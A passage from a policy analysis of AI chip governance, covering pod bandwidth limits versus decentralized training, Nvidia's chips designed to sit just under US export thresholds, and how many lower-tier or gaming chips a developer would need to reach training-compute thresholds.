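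Compressing gradients also reduces the bandwidth that training needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment that compressed them by a factor of 117 without harming the result, although it fine-tuned an existing model rather than training one from scratch. They multiply a 100-fold saving from rarer exchanges by a 100-fold saving from compression, which they admit is rough. On those assumptions, the Llama run would need only 13 megabytes per second for each group of 128 chips. The limit in the 2023 example is about 76 times higher, so it would hardly slow the run.

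Real training runs have moved in this direction, though they remain small by frontier standards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join or leave freely. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) adds that up to 20 participants each held a copy of the model, trained it for 30 steps between exchanges and sent heavily compressed updates. The model was about seven times the size of the one from the largest earlier decentralized run, in 2024.

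*Covenant-72B* reports results broadly competitive with similar-sized models trained in ordinary data centers. The comparison models included Meta's Llama 2, which was already old, so the results aren't evidence that anyone could match a leading 2026 model this way. The run was also fairly small. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is about an eighth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and 1/23 of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

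Slower links still have drawbacks. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests in which eight groups of chips trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model over links of 100 megabits (about a hundredth of a gigabyte) per second. When the groups exchanged data every 100 steps, the chips spent 36 percent of their time computing. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Going from 8 groups to 16 with the same total batch of data also made the model worse. A developer combining 100 pods might therefore have more trouble than the 20 participants in the 72-billion-parameter run, though the problem could shrink as methods improve.

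Methods for training across loosely connected groups of chips will probably improve even if nobody is trying to evade a regulator. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is mainly about handling chip failures. In an ordinary run, one failure can halt the entire cluster. Google's system divides the chips into groups, so the others keep training when one fails, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 independent groups kept 86 percent of the cluster's time productive, against 40 percent for a single group that could shrink when chips failed. Google's physical experiments used only about a thousand chips, but the trained models performed about as well as conventional ones. Any company with a huge cluster has reason to want this resilience, and the same research makes pod limits easier to get around.

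### How low a limit would have to be

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo in their own small cluster, with the servers exchanging data every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, with occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Their monitor easily detected these bursts because they had set its threshold at 1 megabyte per second, but a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would have allowed all of them.

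Scher and Thiergart suggest an even lower limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second for a pod of 128 chips, which is 8,000 times stricter than the 2023 example. This limit would slow even their compressed version of the Llama run about 100-fold.

They also considered a developer who places different layers of one very large model in different pods and passes each token's intermediate results from pod to pod. With a model designed for this purpose, 1 megabit per second would allow 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in the Llama run. At 1 gigabyte per second, the rate would be 100,000 tokens per second, 26 times slower than Llama, and compression could make up much of the difference.

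A limit measured in gigabytes per second is probably obsolete against a capable opponent, while one measured in megabits still looks strong. The stricter limit is harder to enforce, however. Scher and Thiergart note that a 5G phone connection could carry enough data to be useful for training, so inspectors might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software takes only a few weeks of engineering to install, but it runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its readings.

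### Effects on inference

Inference also uses linked chips, and a badly chosen pod would interfere with it. Llama's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 chips partly because larger groups are more efficient. Even that may be too small for some systems, since DeepSeek's technical report describes a unit of 320 chips for generating V3's answers, which wouldn't fit in a set of 256. Many companies also process prompts on some chips and generate answers on others, passing large amounts of working data between them, so these chips would have to be in the same pod.

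Loading a model is also a problem, because Llama would take 75 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that allows full speed about every 48 hours. A simpler answer might be to limit only outgoing data, which the wording of the 2023 request would permit. A pod could then receive models quickly but would still send out its own updates slowly.

Once the model is loaded, plain text fits under almost any limit, but real services send more than plain text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second would send out about 40 gigabytes per second. Their assumptions are deliberately extreme and imply 200 bytes per token, presumably because each answer carries formatting and other data. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would send about 51 megabytes per second. That is roughly 400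 times Scher and Thiergart's limit and more than the 13 megabytes per second that their compressed training run would need. The gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference could therefore disappear unless the pod sent only tokens and a server outside it added the formatting.

Image generation needs more bandwidth. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below their own limit but well above 125 kilobytes per second. Video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. A busy image service would need a higher limit, and a developer could falsely claim to run such a service to get one.

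Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the ones it gets right, so most of the chips do inference. Pods of these chips could send out their attempts as text and occasionally receive an updated model. Limiting outgoing data would barely affect those pods, though it would slow the pod that produced the updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as an open problem. It may be the most serious one, because a pod limit could stop someone from training a model from scratch but still let them improve an existing one.

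### Top tier, mid tier or neither

The two-tier model puts the interconnect restriction on top-tier chips, which people buy to build large clusters. A fixed pod of 64 or 256 would make them nearly useless for frontier training. An adjustable cap would avoid this, but only by requiring permission for every large cluster. If the aim is to know what frontier developers are doing, it makes more sense to keep the membership check and drop the speed limit. The chips would record which others they had connected to, and the owner could connect as many as it wanted. A regulator could use that record to check whether a developer had left chips out of its declared training run, which is the main gap in the metering schemes.

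The case for restricting interconnect is stronger for mid-tier chips, which carry no meters. A limit of 64 chips per pod would not affect a university with 16, but the developer in the earlier example would have had to coordinate 500 separate pods to use its 32,000 unmetered H20s. However, a mandatory limit would require protected links and tamper checks on chips that were supposed to carry only an identity and attestation. It would also impose the repair and resale problems on small owners, few of whom would ever build a large cluster.

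It seems best to make the restriction optional on both tiers. A buyer who accepted a fixed pod could skip metering or get a larger export allowance. The 2023 request followed the same reasoning, and the Commerce Department's withdrawn draft of March 2026 offered small buyers a similar trade using software. The "High Security" certification also works this way, and Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives figures for it. Under rules that are no longer in force, companies in less trusted countries could have imported the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a license, or 1,700 if the chips were certified, perhaps because they had fixed sets or bandwidth limits. Burga opposed requiring such features on every exported chip because many of the features still needed years of development.

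A voluntary scheme would also show whether anyone wants these products, a question BIS asked in 2023. Hospitals and companies that only run finished models might readily accept a fixed pod, since they would lose little.

The exemption should probably have an expiry date. A manufacturer that built the limit into the hardware in 2027 could not tighten it in 2030, and by then the pods might be able to train together over links that once seemed too slow.

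## How chip designers respond to a tier boundary

Nvidia has designed a series of chips to fall just under US export thresholds. Each time the government changed what it measured, the company reduced its chips' performance on the new measure and kept most of their other capabilities. A graduated requirement would give designers a similar incentive to aim just below a tier boundary, but a weaker one, because they could still sell chips above it.

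### Slower links

The export rule of October 2022 controlled a chip only if it reached two limits. One was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. The other was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from chips other than memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a total transfer rate of 664 gigabytes per second.

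A designer therefore had to get below only one of the limits, and Nvidia chose the one on link speed. TechYes (2022) reported that the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers, could communicate with other cards at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, with the same computing power. Cutting the A100's TPP by 4 percent would also have been enough. But the newer H100 had more than three times the permitted TPP, so slowing the links brought both chips under the rule with a far smaller loss of performance. Nvidia followed the A800 with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Intel adapted its Gaudi 2 chip in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

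Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* reports that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. This matters because the rule also covered chips that their owners could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second. A tier boundary would need a similar clause, or a designer could sell a chip at mid-tier speed and let customers restore full speed with an update.

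### Slower arithmetic

In October 2023 the US government stopped using interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, described the new performance density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the change blocked the A800 and H800, along with Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI250X and MI300. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months by then.

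Nvidia responded within weeks to the rule the government announced on October 17. By November 9, Patel and colleagues were reporting that Nvidia had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. They described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

The table shows how Nvidia fitted its chips to the rules. The link speeds include the standard PCIe connection. The TPP and density of the H20, L20 and L2 come from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The gaming cards' TPP is calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

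| Chip and its model | Limit to stay under | Value reached | What Nvidia cut | What stayed strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (A100) | Links of 600 GB/s | 464 | NVLink, by a third | All of the A100's TPP |
| H800 (H100) | Links of 600 GB/s | 528 | NVLink, by more than half | All of the H100's TPP |
| H20 (H100) | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | TPP, by 85% | 96 GB of memory at 4,000 GB/s, full NVLink |
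| L20 (L40S) | Density of 3.2 | 3.13 | TPP, by about two-thirds | 48 GB of memory |
| L2 (L4) | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | TPP, by 20% | 24 GB of memory |
| RTX 4090 D (RTX 4090) | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,710 | TPP, by 11% | 24 GB of memory at full speed |
| RTX 5090 D (RTX 5090) | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,750 | TPP, by 29% | 32 GB of memory at full speed |

All five of the later chips are within 4 percent of a limit. The H20, L20 and L2 fit under different ones because the 2023 rule combined TPP and density in several ways. The L2's density of 5.2 would have been too high for a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, but its TPP was only 1,544, so the density limit didn't apply.

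Once the rules no longer counted link speed, Nvidia had no reason to reduce it, so the H20 kept the H100's full NVLink speed. Different jobs depend to different degrees on a chip's arithmetic, links and memory, so a rule that counts only one or two of these encourages designers to build chips that are good at jobs that depend on the others. Those were jobs that fit on one chip or a few in 2022, and inference in 2023.

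The RTX 4090 D may be the best precedent for how chip designers would respond to a feature mandate. Nvidia gave it 11 percent less total processing performance (TPP) than the RTX 4090 to avoid the advance notification that the 2023 rule required for stronger gaming cards going to China. The comparison isn't exact, because officials could have responded to a notification by requiring a license and then denying it.

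### Memory and "30% to 50% off"

When the government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, it again used bandwidth as a criterion, this time including memory bandwidth. The limits Intel described to its Chinese customers, including 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, later appeared in the AI OVERWATCH Act. In August, Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with the same TPP but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792. Nvidia appears to have again designed a chip to fit within a limit, in this case the new one on memory bandwidth.

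That month President Trump said he might let China have a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip and suggested that Nvidia "take 30% to 50% off of it", according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia was already developing the B30A, a downgraded Blackwell for China that the institute expected to perform significantly better than the H20. It is hard for designers to fit a chip exactly to a limit set as a discount from the best current chip, but such a limit rises whenever the best chip improves. McGuire writes that Trump declined to allow the B30A. Trump instead approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power and which Nvidia hadn't designed to fit any limit.

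### Cars that gained weight

Economists use "notch" for a point where a tiny change in behavior causes a sudden jump in a tax or subsidy. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American examples, the Gas Guzzler Tax and mandatory fuel economy labels. They found that carmakers adjusted fuel economy ratings so that their cars just qualified for better treatment.

Japan's fuel economy rules provide more detailed evidence. The required fuel economy drops in steps as cars get heavier, so a carmaker whose car is just short of a step can get an easier target by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked at all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 configurations a year. When they sorted the cars into 10-kilogram weight groups, the groups right at the steps had more than twice as many cars as their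 neighbors.

Ito and Sallee estimated how many cars carmakers had made heavier by fitting a smooth curve to the other groups and comparing it with the clusters at the steps. They estimated that the policy had made 10 percent of car configurations heavier, regardless of how many of each were sold, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight worked against the aim of saving fuel and made crashes more dangerous for people outside the car, at a cost they put very roughly at $1 billion a year.

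When Japan introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters of cars at certain weights moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, rather than some ordinary engineering reason. Nvidia's chips changed in much the same way between 2022 and 2023.

In Ito and Sallee's model, the distortion is larger when the regulated attribute is easier to change. A chip's TPP is probably easier to change than a car's weight, because the designer can disable some of the arithmetic units on finished silicon and sell the result as a new product. But there are only a few dozen important AI chips, so regulators could look at each one that falls suspiciously close to a boundary, which would be hard to do for 1,700 car configurations.

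Clustering doesn't automatically make a graded rule worse than a single standard. Ito and Sallee simulated both for cars and found that the weight-based rule was more efficient as long as carmakers couldn't trade credits, even though the extra weight offset part of the benefit. The benefit came from making compliance about equally difficult for light and heavy cars, which isn't the reason for grading chips. A reason that fits chips better, which Ito and Sallee mention but don't model, is that when regulators can't target a harm directly, it may help to regulate something that tends to go with it.

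### How far a designer would go

A simple calculation shows how the size of the burden affects the number of chips that designers would move. The dollar figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that:

- each TPP point adds $1.50 to what the designer earns from a chip
- the top-tier features add $1,500 to the cost of each chip, whatever its TPP
- slowing a chip down costs nothing
- buyers care only about performance and price

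Suppose there is a single boundary at 4,800, and a designer plans a chip with a TPP of 5,300. Slowing it down to just below the boundary loses 500 points, worth $750, but saves $1,500. The designer comes out $750 ahead. With a planned TPP of 6,300, slowing the chip down would lose $2,250, so it would be better to include the features. The break-even distance is:

gap = cost of the features ÷ value of one TPP point = $1,500 ÷ $1.50 = 1,000 points

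Designers would therefore avoid the range from 4,800 to 5,800. Chips planned for that range would instead cluster just under 4,800.

A graduated requirement could split the burden, with $300 of features at a lower boundary and another $1,200 at the higher one. The gaps would then extend 200 points above the lower boundary and 800 above the higher one. The last column of the table shows the total performance designers would give up if they had planned one chip at every TPP point.

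| Burden | Gaps | Total TPP given up |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 at one boundary | 1,000 points | 500,000 |
| $300 at one, $1,200 at another | 200 and 800 points | 340,000 |
| $750 at each of two | 500 points each | 250,000 |

Splitting the burden reduces how far designers slow their chips, and the total loss falls by about a third with the $300 and $1,200 steps. It doesn't reduce the number of chips they slow, because the gaps add up to 1,000 points in every case. A chip just below the higher of two boundaries still has its identity and attestation features, whereas a chip just below a single boundary has no governance features. The split adds $300 to the cost of every chip between the two boundaries, all of which would have been exempt under a single boundary at the higher value.

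The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assumed value of $1.50 per point is close to the price of an H100, which is about $1.58 per point at $25,000 per chip, but the profit per point is lower. One more point could also be worth much less than the average point, especially to buyers who mostly need memory. At $0.50 per point, the single gap would be 3,000 points wide.

The $1,500 figure is harder to justify. Even the highest of the earlier estimates for location verification is $125 per chip, which would produce a gap of only 83 points. A secure meter might cost much more, and much of that would be a one-time engineering expense. An expense of $30 million adds $30 per chip for a designer that sells a million chips, but $3,000 per chip for one that sells 10,000, which would produce a gap of 2,000 points. A small designer might therefore stay well below the boundary even if Nvidia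 had no reason to.

The gap shrinks if slowing a chip down also costs money. A cut-down version needs its own testing, packaging and inventory, and if these cost $150 a chip, the single gap would fall from 1,000 points to 900.

### Buyers who want to avoid a feature

Some buyers would pay more for a chip without the features. A company might worry that a meter would reveal how it trains its models, or that location checks would let a foreign government track its equipment. If such buyers would pay an extra $1,000 for a chip without the $1,200 package, slowing a chip down would be worth up to $2,200, and the gap above the higher boundary would grow from 800 points to about 1,470.

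If only some buyers felt this way, the designer could offer two versions, a full-speed chip with a meter and a slightly slower one without. For a chip planned for 1,400 points above the boundary, the slower version would lose $2,100 of performance but gain $2,200 by omitting the meter, a net gain of $100 on each chip sold to these buyers. If the second version cost $5 million to develop, the designer would need to sell 50,000 of them to break even.

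The buyers most willing to pay for an untracked chip would include honest companies with secrets, but also anyone who planned to hide a large training run or move chips to another country. A smuggler might value one at far more than $1,000. Chips below the boundary might therefore go, on average, to riskier buyers than their performance suggests, even though graduated requirements are based on the assumption that less powerful chips pose less risk.

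Other buyers might want the features. A cloud company could use location verification to show customers and regulators where their data is, and certified chips might qualify for larger export allowances. If buyers would pay $400 more for the top-tier package, its net burden would fall to $800 and the gap to about 530 points. If they would pay $1,200 more, designers would have no reason to move.

### Several metrics, and density

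Adding metrics makes a tier boundary harder to avoid only if exceeding any one of them puts a chip in the higher tier. The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its thresholds, so the second metric made avoidance easier. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers a chip that meets any one of its tests, so its bandwidth test alone covers the H20.

The bill's combined limit of 1,700 gigabytes per second for memory and links is particularly restrictive. If a designer kept the H20's links, which carry 1,028 gigabytes per second in total, the memory would have to run at less than 672, a cut of 83 percent. If the memory ran at just under 1,400, the links could carry only about 300. Either way, the chip would lose much of what made the H20 attractive.

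But each added limit also affects chips that nobody is worried about, such as a chip built for scientific simulations, with fast memory but little computing power. And designers can still improve whatever the rules leave out. The bill doesn't limit memory capacity, for example, so a designer could compensate for slow memory by adding more of it.

Density is harder to get around, though the L20 shows that it is possible. The L20 has about the same TPP as the L4 (1,912 against 1,940), but its die is about 610 mm², roughly twice the size. This halves its density, so it falls outside both classes of controlled chips, while the L4 is in the upper class. The extra silicon presumably made the L20 more expensive to produce. The L20 also has twice the L4's memory, so Chinese customers seem to have ended up with a better chip for large models because of the density test.

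The stricter density limit of 1.6 is harder to evade by enlarging the die. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need a die area of more than 1,500 mm² to get below it, and standard chipmaking equipment can't print a die much larger than 850 mm². The designer would have to put two large, mostly idle dies in one package. This suggests setting a tier boundary at a density that designers could get below only by wasting an implausible amount of silicon.

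### Equivalence and marketing

A clause without numbers can deter designers from aiming just below a limit. The U.S. Senate bill covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those already under the export rules. Reasonable officials could easily disagree about whether this would apply to a chip like the H20, which runs the same software as the H100 and beats it at inference but has 15 percent of its TPP.

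The uncertainty discourages designers from aiming 1 percent below a limit, but it also hurts those who need to know the rules two years before a chip goes on sale. An advance ruling would help if officials could give one quickly and keep the design secret. The clause can make a chip covered but not restricted, because a restricted chip must also reach one of the numerical limits. A mandate that used similar language for top-tier chips would have to specify how close a mid-tier chip may come to a top-tier one.

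It might be better to base the boundary on a chip's physical design than on its speed. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave chip factories a warning sign of this kind. If a company headquartered in China or certain other countries orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory should assume that an export license is probably necessary unless it can establish otherwise. A test like this would catch a chip such as the H20, which has the H100's 80 billion transistors even though many of them are inactive.

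Tests based on how a company markets a chip are weaker. The 2023 rule exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. The agency was evidently unsure about this wording, since it asked the public how to define these chips more precisely. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar exemption with no upper limit on TPP, so a gaming card as powerful as an H100 could be exempt.

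A seller controls a product's advertising and, to some extent, its design, but not what buyers do with it. A marketing test is more reliable if it uses physical features, such as whether the card has fast links to other cards and whether it fits in a standard server. It also needs a performance ceiling, because otherwise the exemption becomes more valuable as gaming cards get faster.

### Fixed lists and changing limits

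The January 2026 rule is meant to prevent new chips designed to fit its limits, so it restricts case-by-case review to chips already on sale in the United States when it came out. BIS also requires exporters to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch and to report its memory capacity, link speed and peak power, as well as its TPP and memory bandwidth.

The rule's 50 percent limit on sales to China may be an even stronger defense, because Nvidia couldn't sell any of a chip it made only for China. It would have to sell the weakened chip to Americans first, and few of them would want one. Regulators could apply this idea to a graduated requirement by checking whether a chip just below the boundary has many customers who don't care about the missing features.

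Narrow limits can also lead designers to raise a chip's performance. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) describes a 25 percent US tariff that took effect with the January rule and applies only to chips in two small ranges, one around the H200 and one around AMD's MI325X. The H200 range covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200's memory runs at 4,800, so an upgrade of just over 4 percent would take it out of the range and still leave it well below the export limit of 6,500. On a $30,000 chip, that would save $7,500 in tariffs. Nvidia would have to explain the change in its next license application, and the government could redraw the range.

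Fitting a chip to a limit is more likely to be worth the expense if officials can't change the limit quickly. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, they couldn't change the technical limits until two years after the Commerce Department had given Congress its AI strategy, and a change would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee. A designer who found a gap could count on using it for at least two years. But if limits change often, a chip that takes three years to develop might end up in a different tier from the one its designer planned for.

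### Why a feature mandate isn't an export ban

Nvidia cut the H100's TPP by about 13,500 points to make the H20. At $1.50 a point, that is a loss of more than $20,000 per chip, which was worthwhile only because Nvidia could otherwise sell nothing comparable in China. No designer would cut a chip that far to avoid a $1,200 package of features, because it could sell the H100 with the features instead. So the export record is good evidence that designers notice thresholds and can hit them accurately, but they probably wouldn't go as far under a feature mandate.

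A designer might also save less than the calculation suggests. Companies often sell several products with the same die, as Nvidia did with the H100 and H20. If the top-tier version needs a meter in the silicon, the slower version has one too, and disabling it saves almost nothing on manufacturing. The designer still saves on firmware, support and reporting, and gains whatever extra buyers will pay to avoid the meter.

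This suggests requiring any chip that shares a die with a top-tier chip to keep the top-tier features, so that designers can't avoid them by disabling part of the die. Such a rule would be harsh under an export ban, because chipmakers routinely sell imperfect dies as slower products after disabling the faulty parts, and banning those products would waste usable chips. Under a feature mandate, the slower products would stay on sale with a working meter. The rule wouldn't cover a new die designed from the start to fall below the boundary, but designing one takes years and costs far more than disabling part of an existing die.

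Some features don't need a sharp boundary. The American fuel economy targets that Ito and Sallee describe follow a sloping line instead of steps, so a carmaker has no single size to aim for, although it still gains a little by making every car bigger. A chip either has a meter or doesn't, but the number of location checks or meter readings per year could rise gradually with TPP. A designer who cut a chip's TPP by 100 would then spare its customers perhaps one check a year, too little to justify a new product.

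For features that need a boundary, the best place to set it is in a performance range with few chips. Nvidia's data-center range seems to have a gap between the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, with a TPP of about 8,000, and the slower PCIe version of the H100, with about 12,100. If the boundary were at 10,000, Nvidia would give up $3,150 of performance per chip by slowing that H100 enough to avoid a $1,200 package of features. But other companies' chips can fall in that gap. Amazon's Trainium2 has a TPP of about 10,700, so on the same figures Amazon would save $150 per chip by slowing it to below the boundary.

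## Combining many lower-tier chips

A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. If those chips are in the middle tier, the buyer gets the same total computing power with no meters or location checks. Making tens of thousands of chips work as one machine is harder than buying them, but developers already run clusters of that size.

### The chip count

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days with 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips average 40 percent of their rated peak:

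chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × 0.4 × seconds in 90 days)

A chip just under a TPP of 21,000, the limit in the January 2026 rule, has a peak of about 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It would perform 8.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 12,000 such chips. A chip just under a TPP of 4,800 would perform 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in the same period, and the developer would need about 54,000.

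Either way, the chips' combined TPP is about 257 million, so dividing that total by any chip's TPP gives the number of chips needed. The total is about 21 times the 12 million TPP at which BIS requires a license for data centers that serve Chinese companies. It equals about 16,000 H100s, or 2.5 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China through 2025.

The developer could get by with half as many chips by waiting 180 days, but would need twice as many with 16-bit arithmetic.

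### Anthropic's training figures

Many leading models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that. Some of them had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and that Anthropic wrote that many models used "considerably less".

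Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators set their training threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A run of that size would take about 1,200 chips with performance scores just under 21,000, or about 5,400 chips with scores just under 4,800. A university is unlikely to own 5,400 data-center chips, but many companies could afford them.

These counts are probably too low for a newcomer. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, and a developer also needs computing power for experiments and failed runs. The strongest models may also have taken more computing power. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10<sup>26</sup>, and guesses that one Fable model needed three times as much. At the same 8-bit rate, that would require about 160,000 chips rated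 just under 4,800.

### What the count leaves out

The table applies the calculation to five real chips, using their published specifications. The fourth column assumes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and the last column covers only the chips, not servers or cooling.

| Chip | TPP | Chips for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days | Chips to hold a trillion-parameter model during training | Rated power of the whole set |
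|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,100 | About 90 | 7 MW |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 12,300 | 63 | 12 MW |
| H100 | 15,832 | 16,200 | 200 | 11 MW |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 54,100 | 500 | 31 MW |
| H20 | 2,368 | 108,600 | 167 | 43 MW |

A boundary at 21,000 barely inconveniences this buyer, who would need 12,300 MI325Xs instead of 7,100 B200s. A boundary at 4,800 is a greater obstacle, in large part because of memory. A single copy of the model would be spread over 500 RTX 5090 Ds in about 63 servers, compared with eight servers for the MI325X. Cards that share a copy exchange data constantly, and RTX 5090 Ds have no NVLink, so they would spend more time waiting. If they averaged 20 percent of their peak performance instead of 40, the developer would need 108,000 of them. Methods that let groups of chips train independently for long periods help much less with traffic within a copy of the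 model than with traffic between copies.

TPP also overstates how useful gaming cards are for training. Nvidia's recent cards multiply 8-bit numbers at half speed when they add up the results in the more accurate 32-bit format, which training usually needs. This alone could double the number of cards needed.

Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 12,300 chips would cause about six interruptions a day and 54,100 would cause about 26. Saving training progress frequently and keeping spare servers make this tolerable, but slow training somewhat.

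Electricity is a minor expense by comparison. The RTX 5090 Ds need 19 megawatts more than the MI325Xs, which would cost about $3 million over the 90 days at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the power company would notice a 31-megawatt customer, which matters to a buyer who wants to stay hidden.

The weaker chips cost less in total, even when bought in larger numbers. At $25,000 each, 16,200 H100s cost about $405 million. If a gaming card costs a tenth as much, 54,100 of them cost $135 million, and even 108,000 would cost $270 million. The buyer would spend some of the savings on extra servers and network equipment.

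### Gaming cards as substitutes

The one-tenth figure comes from IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the most detailed study of this kind of substitution. IAPS simulated a Chinese buyer stockpiling high-end gaming cards through 2035, reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing. It considered three scenarios:

- The buyer imports cards legally, but few enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS thought this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded.
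- The buyer invests massively and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because the US government would react, and treated it as an upper bound.
- Enforcement improves, so the buyer has less legal access and turns partly to smuggling.

A well-funded buyer could accumulate hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. Gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center GPUs. But IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster in 2025 and five times faster by 2035.

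The stockpile would have provided enough computing power to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match what IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, which was not yet out, but it would not have kept up with the frontier. It would have amounted to a fifth or less of the computing power IAPS forecast from China's own chips, so the study concluded that a major effort to stockpile gaming cards would depend mostly on whether China's own chips were available.

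News reports cited by IAPS describe Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards for data centers by adding memory or changing the cards' shape. IAPS concluded that Chinese users were probably running small and moderate AI jobs on such cards. Nvidia's driver license forbids using many of these cards in data centers, which limits access to support, and the drivers also cause problems. IAPS judged these obstacles manageable with a lot of engineering.

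The simulations are only as accurate as their forecasts of prices and policy. The comparison with GPT-4 also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep learning to train better models with the same computing power. A stockpile that could have trained a GPT-4-level model in 2024 could train a considerably better one today.

DeepSeek has shown that the approach works at scale with data-center cards. In 2024 its engineers reported that a cluster of 10,000 cheaper PCIe A100s performed close to Nvidia's own A100 servers at about half the cost. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, only slightly above 4,800. The cluster could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak performance, so chips of roughly mid-tier strength could already reach the threshold that Anthropic now recommends.

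### Adding up the chips

A regulator can respond by basing some duties on the total computing power of a cluster or owner, regardless of the chips' tier. Quantity was also a factor in the Commerce Department's withdrawn draft of March 2026.

The most detailed version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt progress toward superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor it above 10<sup>22</sup>. Few supporters of graduated requirements want limits this strict, but the treaty's method of counting chips would work with other thresholds.

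The treaty covers any set of AI chips with more total computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which means a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same set if any of these is true:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second
- they are networked to work on something together

Owners would have to keep covered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments would submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers and update it at least every 90 days.

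The original definition counted only computing power. MIRI added the memory limit after a study of training spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the limit makes such training, when done secretly, much more expensive and easier to detect. The limit also lowers the number of weaker chips an owner can keep outside the system, in some cases by a great deal. By computing power alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside it, but 14 together exceed the memory limit. For the RTX 5090 D, the maximum falls from 53 cards to 40.

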